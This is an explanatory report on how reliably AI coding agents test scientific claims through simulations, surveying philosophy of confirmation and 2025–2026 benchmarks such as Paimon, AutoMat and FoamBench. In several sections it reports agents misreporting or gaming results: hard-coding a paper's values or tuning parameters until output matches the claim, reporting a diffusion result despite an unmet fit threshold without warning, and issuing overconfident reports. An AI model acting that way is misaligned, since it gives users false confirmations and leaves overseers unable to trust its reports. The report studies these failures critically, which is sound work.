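Costello and colleagues apply a similar asymmetry when they grade explanations. An explanation of why a claim is infeasible needs only one sound reason, while an explanation of why it's feasible has to validate every aspect that the expert considers crucial. A sound reason for infeasibility has to rule out every way of achieving the result, as "no solvent survives at 10 volts" would if it were true. The failure of one additive doesn't do this, so the grading is consistent with the table, where one contrary run barely weakens a feasibility claim.

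### Why a failed prediction doesn't identify the error

Suppose a careful simulation shows the electrolyte breaking down at 5 volts. The claim might still be true, because the prediction that the electrolyte would survive also relied on auxiliary assumptions, for example that the author had this additive in mind, that the functional describes it well and that the simulation includes any protective film. The result shows only that the claim or at least one of these assumptions is false.

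Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem described it for theories in physics, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with the orbits of Uranus and Mercury. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, they again kept the theory and proposed another planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

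The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that people exaggerate the problem. He argued that one can always save a claim by blaming an assumption, but that doing so may not be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts much of this, but points out that for Quine the standards of good reasoning are also beliefs that people could revise. This objection probably matters less to a judge than to a philosopher, since the judge and its readers will usually share those standards. The judge's problem is a lack of evidence about which assumption failed.

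When a prediction fails, probability theory can help work out how much to doubt the theory and how much to doubt the assumptions behind the prediction. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, considers a nineteenth-century finding that the Moon's motion was speeding up more than Newton's theory predicted. The prediction had assumed that effects such as tidal friction were too small to matter. Dorling supposes that an astronomer was 90 percent confident in Newton's theory and 60 percent confident in this assumption. After the failed prediction, confidence in the theory falls only to 89.7 percent, while confidence in the assumption falls to about 0.3 percent. Confidence in the theory barely changes because hardly any of its rivals could explain the result without tidal friction or something like it.

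A claim in a press release usually has no such protection. If the claim is false, we would expect the simulation to fail, so much of the blame for a failure should fall on the claim. Dorling makes a related point about Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall. They rose instead, and rival theories easily explained the rise, so the failed prediction badly damaged Marx's theory.

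The philosopher Deborah Mayo objects that this kind of calculation doesn't solve the problem of what to blame. She argues that scientists often do solve it by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. A judge could do this by running the same set-up on an ordinary electrolyte. If the simulated liquid survived to 8 volts, when the real one starts to fail at little more than 4, the set-up would be faulty whether or not the claim was true. Dietrich and Honenberger (2018), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, agree with Duhem that logic alone can't assign the blame. After surveying the proposed solutions, they conclude that extra information to guide the choice makes a solution possible. To look for that information, a judge has to know which assumptions it made.

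### Can anyone verify a simulation?

A successful prediction also has problems. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. They use "verify" to mean demonstrate that the model is true. Engineers use it in a much weaker sense, to mean check that a program solved its equations correctly.

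They first argue that one can prove a statement only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where every symbol has a fixed meaning. Models of nature are open, because they need inputs that people know only partly. To model groundwater, for example, one must specify how easily water passes through the rock. Geologists typically measure this on a much smaller scale than the model's blocks, which may each be metres or kilometres across.

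Even if the model's output matches observations, a different model could have produced the same output, or two errors could have cancelled each other out. Concluding from the match that the model must be true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Suppose a scientist says she'll stay at home and revise her paper if it rains. Finding her at home with the paper doesn't prove that it's raining, because she may have decided to work on it even though it was sunny.

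Oreskes and colleagues are also wary of models adjusted to fit the data. Some hydrologists tune a model on part of their data and "verify" it on the rest, but the second fit is usually poor, so they tune the model again. The paper calls the resulting agreement "forced empirical adequacy". A judge that keeps editing its input file until the answer looks plausible produces the same sort of agreement.

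This argument applies beyond simulation, since Oreskes and colleagues accept that no scientific hypothesis can be verified in their sense. They also accept that matching observations make a model more probable, especially if they are numerous and varied. A judge can therefore still offer evidence, but shouldn't call it proof. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, use "verification" in the engineers' sense and argue that both code and solutions can be verified with a high degree of confidence. They see validation as the bottleneck, with uncertain input data a major difficulty. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some authors considered validation essential, some considered it impossible, and some thought a model could only be invalidated, though part of this disagreement is about words.

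Parker thinks it is usually a mistake to ask whether observations confirm a model. Scientists simplify their models deliberately, so they know from the start that the models are false in some respects. People who believe a model has been "confirmed" may also trust its other results without good reason. She proposes asking instead whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, and defines this in two ways. A model is adequate in a particular instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose, and adequate for a type of use if using it in that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. Both kinds of adequacy depend on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on how well the model represents its target.

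For an AI judge, the purpose is to reach the right verdict on the claim. The one-molecule battery test might reach it by luck, but then it would be adequate only in that instance, not for that type of use. Climate scientists already judge models differently for different purposes. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), they gave some models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other quantities.

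Critics might say that Parker's standard is too demanding, because it's often unclear whether a model is adequate. Joel Katzav, a philosopher who studies climate models, suggests asking instead whether the models' results are "real possibilities", roughly, results that we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to achieve. The battery judge could likewise make a weaker claim, reporting that the additive molecule might withstand 10 volts and that the claim about batteries hasn't been tested.

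Parker also considers the worry that her view faults good models for users' mistakes, since even an excellent model counts as inadequate if the user gives it bad data. She answers that the model is inadequate only for that use, and that the remedy may be to change the method and keep the model. For a judge, that may mean rewriting the specification and keeping the simulator.

In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor way to evaluate data when the people who generate the data are separate from those who use them. An AI judge that borrows a force field or a ready-made input file is in a similar position, because whoever made it probably had a purpose other than testing the claim being judged.

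### What mismatched tests cost

A verdict can be less reliable when the test's specification departs from the claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all claims are true and that a test whose specification matches the claim gives the right verdict 95 percent of the time. If every specification matched, a claim that passed would have a 95 percent chance of being true.

Now suppose that only 80 percent of specifications match and that the other tests pass half the time, whether or not the claim is true. Out of 100 true claims, 80 get a matching test and 76 of those pass. Another 10 pass by luck, which makes 86. Out of 100 false claims, 4 pass a matching test by mistake and 10 pass by luck, which makes 14. A claim that passes therefore has an 86 percent chance of being true.

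Unlike a coin flip, a mismatched test can favor one result. Any electrolyte would pass a test that used the force field with unbreakable bonds. If mismatched tests pass 90 percent of the time, whether or not the claim is true, 94 of the true claims pass and so do 22 of the false ones. The chance that a passing claim is true falls to about 81 percent.

The last column repeats the calculation for a source whose claims are true only one time in ten.

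| Specifications | Chance of truth after a pass | Chance of truth after a fail | After a pass, if 1 claim in 10 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All match | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| 80% match, the rest are coin flips | 86% | 14% | 41% |
| 80% match, the rest pass 90% of the time | 81% | 7% | 32% |

When tests of the wrong claim are easy to pass, few of them produce a fail, so a fail keeps most of its value as evidence against the original claim. If that claim comes from a doubtful source, it is still more likely false than true after a pass, under either kind of mismatch.

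Improving the simulator would have a limited effect. If matching tests were always right but 20 percent of specifications still didn't match, a claim that passed would have a 90 percent chance of being true in the coin-flip case and 84 percent in the lenient case. Halving the share of mismatched specifications would give about 90 and 88 percent, without any change to the simulator.

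## How often does a simulation run to completion but depart from the request?

Researchers have measured real mismatch rates mostly on an easier task than a judge's. An agent receives fairly explicit instructions about what to simulate, and someone checks whether the simulation follows them. A judge can make all the same mistakes and can also misread the claim.

### Benign, loud and silent errors

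Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, describe Paimon, a system of AI agents that simulates atoms from requests in ordinary language. They sort its errors by how harmful and how noticeable each one is. A benign error barely affects the result. A loud error crashes the program or produces obvious nonsense. A silent error lets the simulation finish with output that looks plausible but is wrong.

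An error in one line of an input file can be benign, silent or loud. Suppose the user asks for a time step of 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). If the agent sets 1 femtosecond, the run wastes computing time but gives a valid result, so the error is benign. At 3 femtoseconds the run finishes with corrupted physics, which is a silent error, and at 10 it crashes immediately, which is a loud one. The time step is a numerical setting, but errors in physical settings, such as temperature or boundary conditions, can have the same three outcomes.

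A language model may handle a request correctly once and wrongly the next time, so Park and colleagues repeated each test, usually by generating 100 scripts for the molecular dynamics program LAMMPS from the same instructions. A language model then checked each script against yes-or-no questions such as "Is the time step set to 1 fs?" Human experts separately graded 50 of the scripts and agreed with every pass or fail result.

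The first task was to measure how far lithium ions move through a liquid electrolyte. The basic agent's scripts all had valid syntax, but only 1 percent passed. A correct measurement subtracts any drift of the whole liquid. Every failed script instead subtracted the average motion of the selected atoms, which removes part of the movement being measured. The agent probably confused this step with a separate instruction to remove the system's overall momentum. When a second model marked the relevant passages in the LAMMPS manual for the agent, the pass rate rose to 66 percent.

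Similar help worked on two other tasks. On a heat conduction calculation, marked passages and a panel of critic models raised the pass rate from 42 to 95 percent. The usual mistake was leaving out one required option. On a harder simulation of copper atoms landing on a surface, the same additions raised the pass rate from zero to 34 percent, and a stronger model, GPT-5.4, raised it to 64 percent. Experts graded five of the stronger model's copper scripts and found two loud errors but no silent ones. Loud errors are preferable because an agent can see a crash and try again.

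The team also let Paimon run the whole lithium calculation 30 times, at about 12 hours of graphics-processor time per run. It made no errors in 22 runs, benign errors in four and silent errors in four. In four of the runs with errors, Paimon didn't follow an instruction to extend the simulation if the data didn't fit a straight line well enough. The fit fell just short of the threshold, and Paimon reported the result anyway. In three of these runs it warned the user that the fit was inadequate, which makes such a shortcut much less harmful, and Park and colleagues call these errors benign. In the fourth it gave no warning, and they call that error silent.

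When a single agent received all the same knowledge and tools, it made silent errors in 12 of 30 runs. Park and colleagues caution that this isn't the best a single agent could do.

### LAMMPS scripts that run and simulate the wrong system

In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) tested what models write without an agent system. Eight models each wrote ten LAMMPS scripts for each of three requests, 240 in total. The easiest request was to bring an aluminium crystal to equilibrium at room temperature. The next was to heat a nickel crystal steadily from 300 to 2,500 kelvin. The hardest was to fire a niobium projectile at a niobium target at 2 kilometres per second, across a gap of 1.5 nanometres.

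A parser checked each script's syntax, and LAMMPS then ran the script for ten steps. If a script ran, it was compared with a checklist of physical conditions, such as the spacing of the crystal, the temperature and the heating rate. Experts did this by hand for the five older models, and software did it for the three released in 2026. The syntax was valid in 74 percent of the older models' scripts and 91 percent of the newer models' scripts.

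| Request | Older models: ran as written | Older models: met every condition | 2026 models: ran as written | 2026 models: met every condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium at room temperature | 36 of 50 | 33 | 25 of 30 | 25 |
| Heating nickel | 10 of 50 | 7 | 16 of 30 | 16 |
| Niobium impact | 2 of 50 | 1 | 9 of 30 | 0 |

On the two easier requests, every script from the newer models that ran was also right. On the impact request, the newer models got many more scripts to run, but none of the nine was right. Some of the scripts that ran might crash after the first ten steps. Others would finish but simulate the wrong system, so on this request the newer models produced fewer scripts that failed visibly and more that were wrong without an error message.

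Many of the errors were placeholder values. Several scripts set the spacing of the crystal to 1 ångström, although the real spacing in aluminium is about 4 ångströms. Models often set the projectile's speed to 2000, as if LAMMPS expected metres per second. In the scripts' units, the correct value is 20, and 2000 means 200 kilometres per second.

The most common error was in the format of the force field, which the requests didn't specify. LAMMPS accepts the standard force field for metals in several closely related formats, and specialists usually pick one without being told. Nearly a third of the older models' scripts got the format wrong. This mistake often stops the program, so the team replaced the force field with an empty one to see whether the rest of the script worked. Another 34 of the older models' scripts then ran, but 16 of them contained other errors, so an agent that fixed only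 the crash in those scripts would have been left with a simulation that ran but was wrong.

Holbrook and colleagues then gave two models, working as agents, a tool that ran the automatic checks while they wrote. Five of their six scripts were fully correct. The sixth multiplied by the crystal spacing one extra time, which made the simulated system 3.3 times too large in every direction, or about 36 times its proper volume. It passed every automatic check, but an expert found the error.

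Comparing a script literally with the request isn't enough either. One of the correct scripts started the aluminium atoms at 600 kelvin, although the request was for 300. In a perfect crystal, about half of the initial kinetic energy quickly goes into stretching the bonds between atoms, so the temperature falls to roughly 300. A checker that only matched numbers would have rejected this script, which the expert accepted.

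### Factory models that repeat one mistake

Silent errors also occur with much newer AI models and with a simulator designed for agents. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to build simulations of factories in 18 tasks, ranging from a single machine to published production lines. A discrete-event simulation jumps from one event to the next, such as a machine finishing a part, and calculates results such as hourly output and how busy each machine is.

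The researchers ran each finished factory model 100 times and compared its results with those of a reference model they had written themselves, rather than relying on the agents' reports. Output and utilisation (the share of time a machine or worker is busy) had to agree within 5 percent, and queue lengths and waiting times within 15 percent. Of 243 attempts, 207 passed, six ran out of their token budget, and 30 ran normally but gave wrong answers.

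| Silent error | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Counted an operator's break as working time | 15 |
| Doubled a demand figure that was already doubled | 9 |
| Used the wrong unit of time | 3 |
| Added a priority rule that nobody requested | 2 |
| Modelled a forklift's handling of goods differently | 1 |

The break error came from one task. When a break interrupted work on a part, the agent stopped the machine but left the operator assigned to the part, so the program recorded the operator as busy 94 percent of the time instead of 88. The factory's output was still correct. A judge using this simulation would have reached the right verdict on a claim about output, but it could have been wrong about whether the factory needed another operator.

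Before accepting a factory model, the simulator checks that the model builds and that a short run ends without an error or a deadlock. All of the 30 passed these checks. To find out why, the researchers planted 45 defects in correct models. The checks caught only four, each a missing connection that halted a production line. A factory model can still run with a wrong capacity or time unit.

The researchers then wrote eight checks on behaviour, the factory equivalent of physics checks. One checks that no items appear or vanish. Another applies Little's law, by which the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time they spend there. The checks flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors and raised false alarms on 21 of the 207 correct models. But a single check, that nobody is busy at a stopped machine, caught all 15 break errors, and the researchers wrote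 it after seeing them. The sixteenth flag was a coincidence. The checks therefore detected essentially none of the other errors, because a simulated factory with doubled demand or the wrong clock is still internally consistent.

A clearer request might have prevented the break error. The same agent also wrote six of the tasks as ordinary Python programs. All 18 Python attempts were valid, compared with 15 of 18 in the simulator, where all three failures were break errors. Only the Python instructions defined utilisation as time "busy working on a part". The agent also used different tools, so the definition may not fully explain the difference.

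The reference model can also be wrong. In a larger test, the agent rebuilt experts' published model of a welding workshop. Its three Python versions agreed closely with one another, but their simulated production time per product was about 6 percent longer than the published model's. The researchers traced the difference to an error in the published model, which kept the wrong crane busy. After they corrected it, every new version the agents built agreed with it within half a percent.

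### Errors that agents catch during a run

An agent that can look inside a running simulation may notice a mistake before the simulation produces a result. Han, Uzuoka and Ueda (2026), in *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations*, gave agents this access to a program that represents sand as thousands of colliding spheres. The agents had to adjust four parameters until a simulated compression test matched three measurements on real sand: its stiffness, peak strength and how fast it expands as it deforms. Seven language models tried three times each, and 20 of the 21 sessions reached all three targets.

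The agents made many mistakes along the way. In three sessions, they wrote stresses in pascals into a column meant for kilopascals. They noticed the error when the results showed a peak stress of 900,000 kilopascals, compared with a laboratory value of 403. In two sessions, they reversed a sign. In one of these, Claude Opus 5.5 read stresses with the wrong sign while the program was still preparing the sand, and stopped the run.

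All three sessions with GPT-6.1-sol began the compression with walls that didn't move. In two of them, the agent read a wall speed of zero and interrupted the run. In the third, it found the problem only when it saw the finished curve. Kimi K3 stopped a run after finding that half the spheres touched fewer than two others, which is too few for packed sand. Altogether, agents in eight sessions interrupted a simulation because of something they read from it.

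These agents knew the laboratory values in advance, which a judge usually does not. A result of 900,000 kilopascals is obviously wrong when the target is 403. If the claim concerned a material that nobody had tested, a result that was wrong by a factor of two might look reasonable. Park and colleagues saw this with lithium. Before they added the critics, 17.8 percent of the runs that reached the final stage failed that stage while still reporting a value within a factor of two of the reference. The critics reduced this to 7.5 percent.

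A session could also match the targets with the wrong parameters. One successful session ended with a sliding friction of 0.90 between the spheres, while the other 19 ended between 0.42 and 0.57. That session reproduced the three measurements, but its friction value would have led a judge asked about friction itself to a very different answer. The list of mistakes includes only those that were noticed, so it can't show how often silent errors occur.

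### When the specification is right but the event never happens

The errors in the cases so far were in what the agent wrote, but a simulation can also start from a faithful specification and never produce the situation the user asked for. *AURORA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in simulations that combine drones with road traffic. A typical request is for a drone to follow a van and warn the car ahead when the van gets within 20 metres of it. The simulation can finish normally even if the van never gets that close or the warning never arrives.

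AURORA turns each request into a structured specification, and a fixed program runs it. The researchers tested five language models on 50 requests and measured several things separately. Completion means the simulation finished without an error. Prompt fidelity is how well the specification preserves the request's requirements. A verified pass means every monitored condition held during the run, and a silent failure is a completed run in which at least one didn't.

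| | Completed | Prompt fidelity | Verified pass | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured specification only | 100% | 97–100% | 42–66% | 34–58% |
| With checks, monitoring and repair | 98–100% | 97–100% | 64–84% | 14–36% |

Before repair, GPT-5.5 had perfect fidelity but the highest rate of silent failure, 58 percent. Its specifications contained everything the users had asked for, but the vehicles didn't meet those conditions once they were moving. The same could happen to a judge testing a claim about molten metal if the simulated sample never melts. Comparing the input file with the claim wouldn't reveal this, so the judge would also have to check that the sample melted during the run.

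The verified passes should be read with some caution, because AURORA may repair a failed run by loosening the condition that failed. Wu and colleagues advise reading the pass rate together with the record of repairs. Five of the 50 requests were also impossible by design, so the correct outcome for those was a refusal.

### What counts as success in FoamBench

Published scores for fluid-flow agents have risen quickly, but "success" does not mean the same thing in all of them. *CFDLLMBench* (2025) introduced FoamBench, in which an agent must set up and run a case from a written description in OpenFOAM, a widely used fluid-flow program. FoamBench has 110 basic cases and 16 advanced ones. The descriptions of the basic cases give the geometry, boundary conditions and parameters, so they leave little to interpret.

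By FoamBench's own fairly strict standard, a case succeeds only if the computed flow is close enough to a reference solution (Shi and Zhang, 2026, *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*). Closeness is measured by the normalised mean-squared error, which is the average squared difference between the two solutions, scaled to the size of the reference values. Each case has its own threshold. The best result in 2025 was a success rate of 34 percent on the basic cases and 25 percent on the advanced ones. Foam-Agent, a team of AI agents that plan, write, run and review a simulation, achieved this using Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

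*Foam-Agent* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) reported 88.2 percent for its system on 110 cases with the same language model. But this figure seems to be the percentage of cases that executed successfully, which is how an earlier paper on the system (Yue et al., 2025) defined its success rate. Part of the rise from 34 to 88.2 percent may reflect improvements to Foam-Agent, but part probably reflects this easier standard.

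Shi and Zhang gave the 110 cases to general-purpose coding agents with no special components for simulation. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 106 (96.4 percent) by the strict standard, which they compare with Foam-Agent's 88.2 percent. Since a run has to finish before it can match the reference, the general-purpose agent is ahead on either measure. However, it also used a much newer language model. The project's software page, csml-rpi's *Foam-Agent*, now reports 100 percent success for Foam-Agent with Claude Opus 4.6, so the comparison doesn't show that specialised agents are worse.

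Two of Shi and Zhang's experiments suggest how the generic agent avoided or fixed errors. It succeeded on 80.9 percent of cases without any OpenFOAM tutorials, and on 96.4 percent when it had to read a relevant tutorial first. Letting it run OpenFOAM's tools up to ten times per case, instead of the two that a typical case needs, raised its score from 71.8 to 96.4 percent, so many of its early failures must have been noticeable enough for it to repair. Telling the agent to reflect on its files before running them made no difference.

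A judge won't always have a tutorial that resembles the claim, and scores fall when the case is less familiar. According to *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026), nine of FoamBench's 16 advanced cases are close variants of OpenFOAM tutorials, while seven need new shapes and grids. On four of those seven, MiniMax M2.1 consistently failed to build the geometry, while GPT-5.2 built accurate grids and completed the simulations. In *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026), the agent FlamePilot got all 16 cases to run, but only seven met FoamBench's standard for success.

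"Completed" can mean only that the agent finished its work. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), a study centred on the underground-flow simulator GEOS, also tested Foam-Agent on 30 OpenFOAM tasks. Foam-Agent scored zero on eight, and in several of these it finished without writing all the required files.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, set a higher standard for simulations of wind around buildings. An agent earns numerical credit only if an independent program can recompute its reported values from the raw output and compare them with a reference. Files and records are worth up to 60 of 100 points. A general agent scored at least 60 on 28 of 30 tasks but earned numerical credit on only six. When the researchers added checks that tied each reported number to the raw data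 during the work, 17 tasks earned numerical credit. Failing to earn this credit doesn't always mean that the agent simulated the wrong thing, since missing data can make even a correct number impossible to recompute. But an AI judge has little basis for a verdict if it can't trace its number back to the run.

### Which errors better models remove

The next table gives the share of completed runs that departed from the request or the reference. The tasks and standards differ too much to rank the systems, but none of the rates is negligible.

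| Task | Completed runs | Departed silently |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium diffusion, several agents | 30 | 13% |
| Lithium diffusion, one agent | 30 | 40% |
| LAMMPS scripts, 2026 models | 50 (ten steps each) | 18% |
| Factory models | 237 | 13% |
| Drones and traffic, before repair | 50 per language model | 34–58% |
| Advanced FoamBench cases, FlamePilot | 16 | 56% |

Syntax errors are disappearing, and so are many errors caused by not knowing a program's commands. Stronger models make fewer of both, and access to manuals and tutorials reduces them further. An agent that can run the simulator also fixes most crashes by itself. The improvement is greatest in familiar cases, as the basic FoamBench scores and the aluminium and nickel scripts show.

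Errors that depend on several choices at once have been harder to eliminate. In the niobium impact, the projectile size, gap width, units and boundaries all have to fit together, so a script can be nearly right on every line and still simulate the wrong collision. Unit errors have become rarer but still occur. Claude Sonnet 5.5 twice read a factory's minutes as hours, which made its output 60 times too low.

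Misreadings of the request show the least sign of becoming rarer. The request about demand said that it "has doubled", and the starting model already included the increase. Both Claude models doubled it again in all nine attempts. No agent asked a question in any of the 243 attempts. Taking the majority answer from several runs wouldn't have helped, because the attempts agreed. It would also have failed on the request about the operator's break, where 15 of 18 attempts made the same mistake. A judge constantly has to interpret sentences as ambiguous as "demand has doubled", usually without a reference model to check its answer against.

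## How well do AI agents test claims made by scientists?

In the tests described so far, a person had decided what the agent should simulate. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a claim from a published paper and left them to work out which calculation would test it. Their benchmark, AutoMat, resembles the task of an AI judge, except that experts believed every claim in it was reproducible.

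### From a published claim to a calculation

AutoMat has 85 claims from ten papers in computational materials science. Experts chose numerical results that support the papers' main conclusions, and the papers' authors explained how they had obtained them. One claim is that, in a crystal of caesium, lead and bromine, putting a lead atom where a bromine atom belongs takes 6.1 electronvolts of energy, while the opposite substitution takes 1.3. Other claims rely on molecular dynamics, machine learning, or simulations of dislocations, the line-shaped defects whose movement lets a metal bend.

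The agent receives the claim, the paper and any accompanying files. It has up to 72 hours on as many as 96 processor cores, with LAMMPS and Quantum ESPRESSO already installed. It must plan the work, run it and write a report on whether the evidence supports the claim. It never sees the step-by-step procedure that an expert wrote for each claim.

Some claims leave the agent much more to work out than others. Huang and colleagues count 33 claims for which the agent has to reconstruct the method from the paper, sometimes with a template or example. For another 41, it also gets essential code, data or trained models. For the remaining 11, it gets finished simulation output and mainly has to interpret it.

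A second AI agent, the evaluator, can see the hidden procedure. It inspects the files and logs from each run and gives a score from 1 to 5, with a 4 or 5 counting as success. To calibrate it, experts scored 40 of the runs without seeing its scores. Their agreement with the evaluator, measured by a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.69. The evaluator scored more harshly, giving the lowest score to five runs that experts had placed in the middle. The two agreed on whether a run succeeded in 38 of the 40 cases, and in the other two the evaluator failed a run that the expert had passed. AutoMat's success rates are therefore more likely to be slightly too low than too high.

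### What the agents got wrong

Success rates for the five agent set-ups ranged from 23 percent of claims for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 to 53 percent for Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. Agents succeeded on 37 to 71 percent of claims when they had the essential code or data, but four of the five set-ups almost never succeeded when they had to recover the method from the paper. The exception was Opus 4.6, which succeeded on about a third of these claims, judging from its other rates.

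Papers that report DFT results usually leave out the input files and some of the parameters an agent needs, because the authors expect readers to know what is standard. But missing parameters can't explain why success rates were still only 36 to 45 percent on finished output, where there was no simulation left to set up.

The evaluator also labelled what went wrong in each run. A run could have several labels or none.

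| Agent | Incomplete procedure | Departed from method | Execution failure | Overconfident report | Circular reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 47% | 19% | 14% | 9% | 7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 31% | 29% | 20% | 9% |
| Custom workflow, Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 29% | 40% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Code, Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 32% | 26% | 21% | 22% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 66% | 20% | 16% | 7% | 6% |

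In an incomplete procedure, the agent might skip the step in which atoms settle into their lowest-energy positions, or check only part of the data. Departures from the method include using the wrong units and testing a machine-learning model on its own training data. In circular reasoning, the agent copies a value from the paper into its code, or tunes parameters until the result matches the claim.

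Circular reasoning is probably the worst of these failures for a judge, because an agent that tunes its simulation to match the claim can confirm almost anything. An agent that stops halfway may have no verdict, but the user then at least knows that the claim remains untested. Kimi K2.5 had the fewest incomplete procedures but by far the most circular reasoning, while GPT-5.4 left the most procedures incomplete and seldom overstated its results. The labels are rough, though. Experts and the evaluator agreed on at least one label, or that none applied, in only 68 percent of 73 audited runs.

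Agents usually understood the claims. Huang and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the same materials but only let it read them, and the evaluator gave it 4.88 out of 5 for understanding the claims and 3.83 for getting the parameters right. On 28 of the 85 claims, it understood the claim well but did poorly on the method and parameters. Nobody calibrated the evaluator for this experiment, so the exact scores may be off, but the gap suggests that the difficulty is in turning a claim into a specification.

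A more rigid workflow didn't fix this. The custom workflow in the table made Sonnet 4.6 plan before it could change any files, then prepare the software, run the steps in order and assess the results. With this workflow, Sonnet 4.6 produced about half as many overconfident reports as it did in Claude Code, but it had more execution failures and no clear overall advantage.

### Two failures and a questionable success

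One AutoMat claim describes how an extra bromide ion moves through the caesium crystal by squeezing between the regular sites. The simulation needs 161 atoms, but the input file that came with the paper had 159 because it was for a different process, in which an ion hops into an empty site. The agent noticed the mismatch, whereas a less careful one could have run the file and got a plausible answer about the wrong process. But the agent then gave up less than nine minutes into the job, without building the structures it needed.

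Another agent was testing the claim about swapped lead and bromine atoms, and needed a data file for each element. The bromine file was version 1.4, so the agent assumed the caesium and lead files were too. Those files are version 1, so the agent searched for files that don't exist and then reported that it couldn't continue. A judge that guessed a filename wrong in this way would report that the claim was untestable.

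The third case counted as a success. The claim was that a small neural network trained to predict which crystal phases form in an alloy is about 89 percent accurate on test data with temperatures between 1,250 and 1,450. The data had 35 input columns, none clearly labeled as temperature, and the values had been rescaled. In the authors' procedure, temperature is the last column, and the range corresponds to rescaled values from 0.384 to 0.576.

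The agent loaded the right network and used the right definition of accuracy, but it guessed that temperature was column 18. It then tried several ranges of values and kept the combination that came closest to the published figure. Its result was 88.94 percent, and the evaluator gave the run a 4.

This match is weak evidence for the claim because the agent changed the test conditions and used the claimed answer to choose the new ones. If the network's accuracy in the real temperature range had been only 80 percent, the same search could still have found another subset with an accuracy near 89 percent. Someone who checked only the final number would not have noticed the problem.

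### What the 53 percent leaves out

Experts believed all 85 claims in AutoMat were reproducible, so an agent that refutes one has very likely made a mistake. False confirmations are much harder to detect, because an agent that always concluded "supported" would give the right verdict on every claim, although it would get low scores for missing evidence. The evaluator's review of the method can expose some unjustified confirmations, but the neural network case shows that it can also miss one.

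The instructions may also encourage agents to confirm claims. They tell the agent to "reproduce the given claim" and to try to repair faulty code before concluding that the claim isn't reproducible. This is sensible when the claim is true, but a judge needs more neutral instructions, and AutoMat can't show how agents would behave with them.

The top score requires the authors' exact method, so the scores measure more than the accuracy of verdicts. This is fair for many AutoMat claims. The claim about swapped atoms begins "Our neutral calculations resulted in", so it is about a calculation, and the authors' functional and data files are part of the claim. But if a press release claimed that such defects are rare in the real crystal, the judge would be free to choose the functional. Copying the authors' choices would then risk repeating their mistakes, and a judge that used a better method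 would deserve credit for it.

### Results with later models

AutoMat's published results cover models released up to March 2026. The closest test of later models is *CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026), which gave 94 tasks from 15 recent materials studies to agents using nine models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and two versions of Gemini 4. With full instructions, the agents passed between 62.8 and 97.9 percent of the tasks. These scores are high, given that the median task has 12 checks and an agent must pass all of a task's checks to pass it.

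The researchers ran the computationally demanding simulations in advance to avoid rerunning them. An agent either prepares a simulation's input, which a program compares with a reference, or analyses the output. All three models with a published breakdown were weakest at preparing the input.

| Model | Prepared inputs correctly | Analysed outputs correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37% | 79% |
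| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% | 97% |

The program checks only the settings that matter for the study's result. For example, it checks whether magnetism is on for a magnetic material, but not for a nonmagnetic one. It also accepts a different file if the physics is the same. Most of the input failures are therefore unlikely to be harmless differences in style. Across the benchmark, the researchers attributed more failures to scientific errors than to misuse of the software.

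These tasks are easier to translate than AutoMat's claims because the prompt states the scientific target and, in the full version, the method. The researchers also chained tasks into eight longer workflows in which the agent ran everything itself. The stronger agents did worse only when a long workflow was combined with reduced guidance. That condition is also the most like a judge's work. Zhang and colleagues report that agents overlooked anomalies in their own results that an experienced researcher would notice.

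So 53 percent probably understates what current agents could do on AutoMat, but we can't use CompMat-Bench to estimate by how much. Zhang and colleagues counted at least 31 AutoMat claims from a single paper, so an agent that happens to handle that paper's methods well could score much higher.

Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, reach a more favourable conclusion about a neighbouring field. Their examples include the claim that a model's relative mean square error is below 5 percent. Such a claim includes both the quantity to measure and the threshold for passing, which claims about materials often don't.

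### Checking an answer against a simulator

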